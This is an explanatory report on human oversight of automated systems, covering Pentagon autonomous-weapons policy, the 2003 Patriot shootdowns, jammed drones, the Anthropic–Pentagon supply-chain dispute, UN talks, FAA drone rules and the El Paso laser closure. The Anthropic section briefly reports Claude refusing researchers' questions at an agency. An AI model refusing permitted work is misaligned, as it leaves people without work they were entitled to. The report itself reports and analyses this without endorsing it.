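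In July, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, told robotaxi companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. California has since passed another law, SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. Its main change is a local penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies will also have to provide technicians who can help at the scene and tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. The technicians may be more useful than the penalty, since an ambulance can't wait 30 minutes and someone at the scene can move a car when the remote staff are overwhelmed.

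## Human judgement over armed drones

In war, an enemy tries to cut the link between a weapon and its operator, whereas a robotaxi company loses contact with its cars by accident. What the weapon does after losing contact can kill people. Drones that track a target by themselves are already in use, unlike the imagined combat aircraft run by AGI, so armed forces have had to decide which parts of an attack a person must control.

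### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

DefenseScoop (2023) describes the two kinds of weapon that the directive covers. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only the targets an operator has selected.

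Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, the 2023 revision clarified which autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions.

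The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, then let it find the targets. The senior review doesn't apply to certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for an urgent military need.

Much depends on the word "appropriate", which neither version explains, as the Arms Control Association points out. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to do so. The wording is deliberate. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, and changing it would have been very significant. A single standard would work badly, since a ship's gun firing at missiles and a drone flying over a town need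 different kinds of supervision. But no design can clearly fail a test of "appropriate" judgement, because engineers can't measure whether judgement was appropriate in the way they can measure whether an operator is able to stop a weapon within five seconds.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed aircraft and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore probably does not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve, where automation bias is a particular danger. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive does not bind police, border forces or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

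### A revision due in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, but also for faster adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That period ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its policy.

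The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

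A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This account of the present need not contradict the doctrine, which describes the future. Preparations for that future include an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the plans to establish it.

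### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies targets and can fire by itself or leave the decision to the crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. A Patriot system's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and on the crew's screen it appeared to be coming towards them. The system sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder was not working. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

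The board found that the software's criteria were too broad, because its developers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their screen with what other units saw. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting looked like the most dangerous choice.

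On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, recounts the case in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire automatically. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare for an attack. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready.

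A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would cause nearly a third of its missile warnings. Crews who had learned to trust an almost perfect classifier would have little reason to expect this.

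The task force recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control. The Army had its research laboratory study how crews worked with the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who took part, later argued that technical fixes were easier to obtain than deeper changes to training. Crews who rarely had to intervene needed more expertise than their role seemed to require, as Bainbridge had predicted for industrial plants.

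Both shootdowns also show that having a "human in the loop" guarantees little. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision, but the software supplied almost everything they knew about the target. The directive requires an understandable display, but this would help such a crew only if the display also showed why the software had chosen its label and how often that label was wrong.

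### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that carry a drone's video to its pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. Manufacturers have responded with modules that can finish an attack without a radio link. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, examines the video, selects a vehicle and locks the module onto it. The software then compares successive camera images and steers to keep the vehicle in view. The pilot can usually still call off the attack while the link lasts, but if jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards the vehicle.

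The pilot therefore has to decide, before the link fails, whether the vehicle is a legitimate target and whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. Once the link fails, the software controls the flight and, in effect, determines whether the object on camera is still the one the pilot chose. It may switch to a similar vehicle if the first passes behind a tree.

If the pilot locks on from 500 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, it will hit 25 seconds later. In that time, a civilian car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover almost 350 metres and reach the target from outside the camera's view. The pilot has less to predict when the unattended flight is shorter.

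Under the Pentagon's definitions, this drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. A drone that loses its link and starts searching for any tank in the area is autonomous. The original 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from selecting new targets by themselves if communications failed. The two kinds of drone may differ only in their software, so an outsider can't tell them apart by examining them. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack.

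Autonomous navigation can bring a large military benefit. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her estimate comes from wartime conditions, not a controlled comparison, but even a much smaller improvement would save many drones and expose fewer pilots. Some drones instead keep the pilot in control through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

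A drone without a communications link can't receive instructions, so its designers have to decide in advance when it should abandon an attack. They could make the target lock expire after a set time, keep the drone within a small area, and have it disarm if its confidence that it is following the same vehicle drops too low. Each limit will cause some attacks on genuine targets to fail. Setting the minimum confidence for continuing an attack is therefore a decision about civilian risk, and a commander should approve it before the flight instead of leaving it to a programmer.

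### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Negotiations over how the Pentagon could use Claude later broke down. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

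Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary. Anthropic was asking for more than the law requires, because existing law restricts how armed forces use autonomous weapons but doesn't specifically ban them. The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive on these weapons, so a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would allow whatever a later directive permitted.

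The Pentagon objected to a supplier limiting lawful military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it also feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during such an operation. As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible operation under its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

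On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that it did not meet the law's requirements and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

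The second law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, covering "any person", while the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent and held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain operations. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

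The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, although contractors have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) used three earlier reversals to predict in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case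 Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

The Pentagon is right that a refusal in the middle of an operation can be dangerous. That is a reason to test the model and agree on its limits before anyone depends on it, or to choose another supplier. It doesn't show that the model is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic's restriction would be a weak safeguard by itself, because a company can rarely see what happens in a classified operation and the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that accepts its terms.

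### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of experts two more years to develop an "instrument" on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

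Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most others support. In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

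Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline, but the countries that opposed a binding treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028.

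### A ban, rules on control, or neither

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the likely civilian harm against the military advantage. A sensor may detect that a man has a rifle but not that he is trying to surrender. The UN human rights office also warns that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals.

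A ban would be difficult to verify, because a software change alone might turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one. Countries may also leave the ban when they feel threatened. Five European neighbours of Russia have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Still, a ban can influence what manufacturers sell and what armies will admit to using, even if some powerful countries never join.

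Rules on human control could instead limit a weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and require that someone can stop it. Armed forces could test most of these limits. However, the Patriot crews had formal control and would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval. A useful rule would also ensure that the person has enough time, information independent of the weapon's software, and practice at recognising its mistakes. It would also cover what happens when the link fails.

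Opponents of a fixed human role argue that it could cause deaths or lose wars. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 25 kilometres from a ship arrives in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together, a person has about eight seconds to consider each one. A rule requiring a drone to stay in contact with its pilot until impact would also let an enemy protect any target with a jammer. A country that obeyed such a rule might also face one that did not.

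This argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where the targets are objects, the area is small and a delay can kill the crew. Even there, automation killed the pilot of the F/A-18. The argument is weaker for attacks on people, because the attacker can often postpone a doubtful strike. The claim about losing wars depends partly on predictions about rivals' weapons, which outsiders can't check, but experience in Ukraine shows that the claim is more than speculation.

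A treaty could set different rules for these cases. It could let a ship's defences fire automatically at missiles within a fixed area but require a person to select every human target. It could also let a drone that loses its link finish an attack on a vehicle its pilot had chosen, but forbid it to search for another. To enforce that rule, investigators would need a record of who selected the target and when the link failed. Armed forces could start keeping such records now, before the experts report in 2028.

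## The American rule for drones flown out of sight

A delivery drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) normally keeps its radio link, unlike a jammed armed drone, but its operator can't see whether another aircraft is coming. The United States has so far dealt with this problem one operator at a time. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, under which some aircraft with people on board would have to give way to drones. As of 3 December 2026, it had not issued the final version.

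### Permission case by case

Part 107 has governed small drones since 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. A certified remote pilot commands each flight, and somebody must normally be able to see the drone. The drone must give way to every other aircraft.

A company that wants to fly drones out of sight needs a waiver or an exemption. It has to show the FAA, among other things, how its drones will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

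More than 48,000 BVLOS flights took place under this system in the first phase of BEYOND, an FAA test programme, according to The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country*. The FAA still approves new kinds of operation this way. In November 2026, it allowed Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf, inspect a pipeline and simulate a delivery, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

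Case-by-case approval lets the FAA set conditions that suit each location. But every company has to justify its flights separately, and other pilots have no simple way to know which conditions apply to a drone they might meet. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists a waiver process improved with AI, which may help the companies but not the other pilots.

### A company in charge instead of a pilot

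Part 108 would let companies routinely fly drones out of sight, at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and from sites with controlled access. The aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms) with cargo, 24 times the Part 107 limit. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need approval for the area they fly in and would have to give its boundaries and a rough number of daily flights. They would also need adequate radio coverage and a procedure for losing the link to the drone.

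The rule would create two kinds of authorisation. A permit would last 24 months and cover lower-risk work, with limits on fleet size, drone weight and the scope of the operation. A certificate would not expire and would allow larger operations, after a more thorough review. Its holder would need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal way of finding risks and acting on them.

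The FAA also proposed sorting areas into five categories by population density, with stricter conditions where more people live. Permits would allow flights over areas up to Category 3, and operators would need certificates for Categories 4 and 5, according to the law firm Pillsbury. European regulators instead start from the operator's own assessment of the risk.

The largest change to human oversight is that nobody running a flight would need a pilot certificate. The company would be accountable for the operation. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for safety, security and staff training, and flight coordinators to watch over the aircraft and step in if necessary. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones a company could fly at once.

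An experienced aviator writing in Commercial UAV News considered this shift the most important implication of the proposal. A good argument for the shift is that a company that may lose its certificate has a reason to add a second check. Sky Elements lacked one, and punishing the Orlando pilot would not have added it.

A personal licence also has advantages. A certified pilot has passed a test that the employer didn't set, and can lose the licence for flying when it isn't safe. A flight coordinator who wants to stop a profitable operation would have no licence to support that decision. The proposal would limit duty to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week to reduce tiredness. It would also require companies to train their staff and check that they are fit for work (DLA Piper, 2025).

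Company training is good enough only if it prepares staff for the rare flight that goes wrong. Bainbridge warned that routine work gives little practice for such events. The FAA could test the training directly by having companies simulate a lost link or an approaching aircraft without warning the coordinator, and recording what happens.

### Keeping aircraft apart

Drones would avoid one another mainly through automated data service providers, which the FAA would regulate under a companion rule, Part 146. An operator sends its planned route to the service, which compares it with the routes of other drones. If two drones would be in the same place at the same time, one plan has to change before takeoff. During the flight, the service checks that each drone keeps to its plan. An operator could run its own service or hire one.

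This does much less for crewed aircraft. An analysis by the Experimental Aircraft Association, quoted by General Aviation News (2025), describes the system as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" with no current connection to air traffic control technology. The FAA's fact sheet mentions services that separate drones from crewed aircraft, but a service can do that only if it has data on their positions.

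Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts their position. The FAA calls an aircraft cooperative if it broadcasts with ADS-B Out or an approved alternative. Under Part 108, every drone would have to detect and avoid cooperative aircraft, which it can do fairly easily with a radio receiver. Detecting a non-cooperative aircraft takes a camera, a microphone, radar or another sensor. The FAA proposed to require this only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busy airports, and over Category 5 areas, the most densely populated.

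GAO found that the companies flying out of sight today also rely heavily on ADS-B, though they often add other sensors. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* describes much of the technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position as too heavy, too expensive or too prone to interference. The FAA is still funding research on this technology. In October 2026, it awarded $12 million to 19 drone projects, including one on passive radar and one on ground-based systems that help drones avoid other aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research*.

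Part 108 would also replace the drone's traditional airworthiness certificate with a declaration by its manufacturer. The manufacturer would test the design against standards that industry groups write and declare that it complies, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. The manufacturer would have to keep its test data and a record of changes to the design.

Declarations should make approval faster and cheaper, and manufacturers know their products better than the FAA does. But a serious problem found late would delay sales, so manufacturers have a motive not to find one, as did the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case. Much therefore depends on the standards. Drone companies interviewed by Aerospace America generally welcomed the draft rule, but one executive asked what equipment would satisfy the duty to stay out of the way of other aircraft. Until a standard settles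 that question, neither the manufacturer nor the FAA can show whether a drone complies.

### A delivery drone meets a crop duster

Suppose a pilot is spraying a field in open countryside at 60 metres a second. The aircraft has no ADS-B Out and doesn't need it there. A delivery drone is flying towards it at 30 metres a second, so the two are closing at 90 metres a second.

Today the drone has to give way. To get FAA approval, the delivery company had to explain how it would detect other aircraft, and in this example it uses ground radar. The radar detects the crop duster two kilometres from the drone, about 22 seconds before they would meet, and the drone's software steers the drone away, so the crop duster's pilot may never know it was there.

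Under Part 108 as proposed, the crop duster has to give way because it isn't broadcasting its position and none of the exceptions applies. The drone isn't required to have a sensor that can detect the crop duster. The pilot therefore has to spot a small drone ahead while flying a few metres above the crop and watching for wires and trees. If the pilot first sees the drone at 500 metres, there are less than six seconds to avoid a collision.

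The drone would carry anti-collision lights and broadcast Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a digital licence plate. But it would not transmit ADS-B, so a cockpit display of ADS-B traffic would not show it. In Leveson's terms, the proposal makes the pilot the controller responsible for avoiding a collision, without a dependable way to observe the drone. The pilot may die in a collision, while the drone company would lose a drone.

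If the crop duster has ADS-B Out, the drone receives its signal at five kilometres and must give way, with about 55 seconds to do so. This is the best argument for the FAA's approach, because a cheap receiver on the drone detects the other aircraft, a task the pilot does badly by eye.

The table shows who would have to give way in different places. It follows the FAA's January 2026 notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The last row follows a summary by the National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025).

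| Where they meet | Crewed aircraft is broadcasting | Crewed aircraft is not broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Open countryside | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |
| While the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Class B or C airspace | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
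| In a "shielded area", such as within 50 feet of a power line | Crewed aircraft gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |

The shielded areas also include strips along railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. The FAA defined them as places where it expects no crewed aircraft, which makes sense for a drone inspecting a cable, but crop dusters do cross power lines. At 60 metres a second, the pilot in the example would pass through the 100-foot strip around a line in half a second. With ADS-B Out, the pilot would have priority on one side, lose it over the line and regain it on the other, which is too quick for anyone to follow the rule in flight.

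Broadcasting equipment can also fail without the pilot noticing. The pilot then still expects the drone to give way, but the drone receives no signal and continues as if no aircraft were there. According to NAAA, pilots who carry ADS-B only to gain priority over drones could also legally switch it off, and a pilot who forgot to switch it back on would be in the same position. A warning light would help pilots notice a failed transmitter, and the FAA later asked the public about one.

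### Who should carry the equipment

The two groups most opposed to the proposal fly low or represent people who do. NAAA called the right-of-way changes the most dangerous part and wanted pilots and drone operators to share the duty to see and avoid each other's aircraft. It considered the shielded areas the greatest threat to crop dusters and to firefighting, police and ambulance aircraft. In 2022, an FAA advisory committee had proposed shielded areas twice as wide, which NAAA also opposed.

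The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, made a similar argument. In formal comments, AOPA (2025) recommended that priority continue to depend on manoeuvrability, and opposed any blanket priority for drones over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Under the existing rules, for example, a powered aeroplane gives way to a glider, which can't climb at will. In *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, AOPA complained that the FAA had moved the burden of avoiding collisions onto aircraft with people in them, despite many requests not to.

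Drone companies mostly liked the proposal. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from their trade association AUVSI, supported the right-of-way changes and described the existing waivers as a patchwork that had held the industry back. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion article, defended the 2022 committee's version of the changes, arguing that an aircraft broadcasting a precise location is easier to avoid and that few crewed aircraft fly below 400 feet. Few do fly that low, but the most likely to are crop dusters, gliders and some helicopters, which are also among the aircraft that don't have to broadcast.

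The business aviation association, NBAA (2026), took a third position and supported electronic position-sharing for all airspace users. Some commenters on the proposal went further and called compulsory broadcasting at low altitude the only workable way to prevent collisions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost and burden.

Its proposal puts some of the same pressure on pilots without requiring them to buy anything. A pilot who chooses not to pay has to avoid drones that are very hard to see. A direct requirement would be clearer, and drones would reliably receive a signal. But it would also make every low-flying pilot pay so that delivery companies could use the same airspace, which is why some commenters wanted drone operators to bear more of the cost.

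The *A54 Final Report* (2021) used simulations and flight tests to study right of way at low altitude. It found that the existing rules for crewed aircraft can apply to drones, but that rules based on pilots seeing each other need updating, so it does not fully support either side. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association has called for rigorous safety standards for everyone in the airspace, including drone operators, but this does not settle who should give way.

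### Would the proposal make collisions less likely?

The answer depends on how many pilots would start broadcasting and how well drones can already find those who don't. Suppose that in 100 encounters, 80 of the crewed aircraft broadcast and drones miss 1% of those. Suppose too that pilots fail to see the drone in time in 70% of encounters, whatever the drone does. If the drones carry sensors that find 80% of the 20 aircraft that don't broadcast, neither side sees the other in time in about three encounters. If the companies remove those sensors because the rule no longer requires them, the number rises to about 15.

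To get back to three, about 96 of the 100 pilots would have to broadcast under the rule, instead of 80. If the sensors were poor and found only 20% of silent aircraft, 84 would be enough. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. It shows that the FAA could be right if today's sensors are bad and pilots respond strongly to the incentive, and badly wrong if neither is true.

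The FAA could measure both. It already asks companies how their drones detect other aircraft, and it could survey low-flying pilots about what equipment they carry. After the rule takes effect, the agency would need to count close encounters as well as collisions, since collisions should be too rare to give an early warning. The fact sheet lists lost links, unplanned landings, data service failures and property damage above $500 among the events operators would report, but it doesn't mention close encounters with crewed aircraft, which are the most relevant to this dispute.

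The FAA could also have switched the right of way without relaxing the duty to detect. It could let drones keep their course in some places and still require them to avoid any aircraft they can detect. That would cost drone companies more, but it would keep a second chance to prevent a collision if a pilot doesn't see the drone.

### Comments, an audit and a missed deadline

The FAA received about 3,100 comments by 6 October 2025, and more than half discussed right of way. Some commenters said that the rules would be confusing because they changed from place to place, and that crewed aircraft would find it hard in practice to give way to drones. Others objected that sensors for detecting silent aircraft, which the FAA required only in some cases, would be prohibitively expensive and were of unproven value.

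On 6 January 2026, the FAA held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations. Participants generally supported ADS-B or an alternative, though some doubted that ADS-B was practical everywhere at low altitude. Some wanted the FAA to specify what a device must achieve and leave the choice of technology to manufacturers.

The FAA then reopened comments from 28 January to 11 February on seven questions, most of them about portable devices that could broadcast a position more cheaply than ADS-B Out. It asked whether suitable devices already existed, how soon others could reach the market, and what drawbacks there would be to requiring a device to warn the pilot when it fails. The questions were sensible, but the FAA had made priority depend on such devices before it knew whether anyone could buy one. It refused to extend the 14-day period, saying people had already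 had a chance to discuss these subjects, according to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*.

In its notice, the FAA said that commenters who opposed more equipment for crewed aircraft had not offered solutions to the practical problems with its proposal. This seems slightly unfair. Requiring drones to detect every aircraft is a solution, though it may be too expensive, and AOPA had proposed keeping the existing order of priority.

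GAO published its audit on 10 February, one day before comments closed. It found that the FAA had proposed requiring drones to detect and avoid other aircraft but had not planned for two-way communication between drones and crewed aircraft. A crop-duster pilot can broadcast the aircraft's position to a drone but gets no reply confirming that the drone has detected it and will turn. GAO's one recommendation was that the FAA define government and industry responsibilities and set technical milestones. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, agreed. GAO did not decide who should have the right of way.

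A June 2025 order from President Trump called for a final rule by 1 February 2026. The FAA missed that deadline, and DroneXL attributes the delay mainly to the right-of-way dispute. On 10 July the FAA sent its final text to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews important federal rules before agencies publish them. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted at the time that the text was not public. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the FAA had changed its position.

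Congress set a separate deadline in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which gave the agency 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. On 3 December, the rule was still under review, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The FAA has therefore not yet announced whether silent aircraft must give way, where drones must be able to detect them, whether a portable device will count as broadcasting, or how wide the shielded areas will be.

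Part 107 and the individual approvals remain in force until a final rule changes them, so the drone still has to give way to the crop-duster pilot. In AVweb's *Part 108's Implications for Drone and GA Safety*, Paul Rossi, safety director at the drone operator Causey Aviation Unmanned, explained that companies with short-range BVLOS waivers don't know whether they can keep them or will have to move to Part 108.

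## The El Paso airspace closure of 2026

While the FAA was still taking comments on who should give way to drones, it got into a more urgent dispute with two other federal departments over their use of a laser against drones near a commercial airport. On the night of 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, a city of nearly 700,000 people, but lifted the order the next morning.

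### What happened that night

The weapon was a 20-kilowatt vehicle-mounted laser that the Pentagon had lent to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency within the Department of Homeland Security. According to Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026), CBP staff fired it at an unidentified target near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport.

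The FAA issued its notice at 8:32 p.m. local time, and the closure began at 11:30 p.m., according to a copy published by the blog Show Me Progress (2026). It covered a circle with a radius of 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), from the ground to just under 18,000 feet. AIN's *Surprise FAA Notams Wreak Havoc in Texas and New Mexico* (2026) reported that even police and medical flights had to stay out. The FAA cancelled the notice at about 7 a.m. the next morning but left a similar closure in place over part of southern New Mexico for several more days.

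Airlines cancelled 14 flights and delayed 13. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, more than 40 miles away, and that surgical equipment did not reach the city's hospitals. The mayor and the local member of Congress said the FAA had not warned the city.

### Conflicting explanations

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, first said that the government had acted against a drone flown by a Mexican drug cartel. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) note that the military counted more than 1,000 drone incursions a month along the border in 2024, and that these don't normally lead to airspace closures.

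Their sources said that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet on 20 February to discuss the laser's risks, but the Pentagon wanted to use the laser around El Paso before then. The dates fit this account well, since the closure was due to end on 21 February and would have kept aircraft away until the two sides had talked.

It is still unclear whether the FAA was reacting to a shot that CBP had already fired or to plans for more shots. Reports also differ on what the shot hit. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cited a US official who said that CBP thought it was shooting down a cartel drone but had apparently hit a party balloon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot hit nothing.

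The agencies also disagree about what they told each other. At a Senate hearing on 26 February, Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson said that his department had shared technical data with the FAA for over 14 months and had notified it before firing. Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) quotes Senator Tim Kaine's reply that, according to press reports, the notice came only minutes before the shot. According to a letter from Duckworth (2026), a senator on the aviation subcommittee, the FAA said the Pentagon had not provided the data needed to assess the risk.

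These accounts can all be true, because two agencies can exchange data for 14 months and still leave out data that one of them needs. Duffy denied that communication had been lacking. But according to Duckworth, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told members of Congress in a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

### The military shoots down a border agency's drone

About two weeks later, the military used the same type of laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Federal officials confirmed to CBS News that the drone belonged to CBP. The network's *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates the shot to Wednesday 25 February, although other reports date it to Thursday. In a joint statement, the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and did not say who owned it.

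The FAA expanded an existing flight restriction around Fort Hancock. This closure did not affect commercial flights but was due to last until 24 June, according to Slayton (2026) in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser*.

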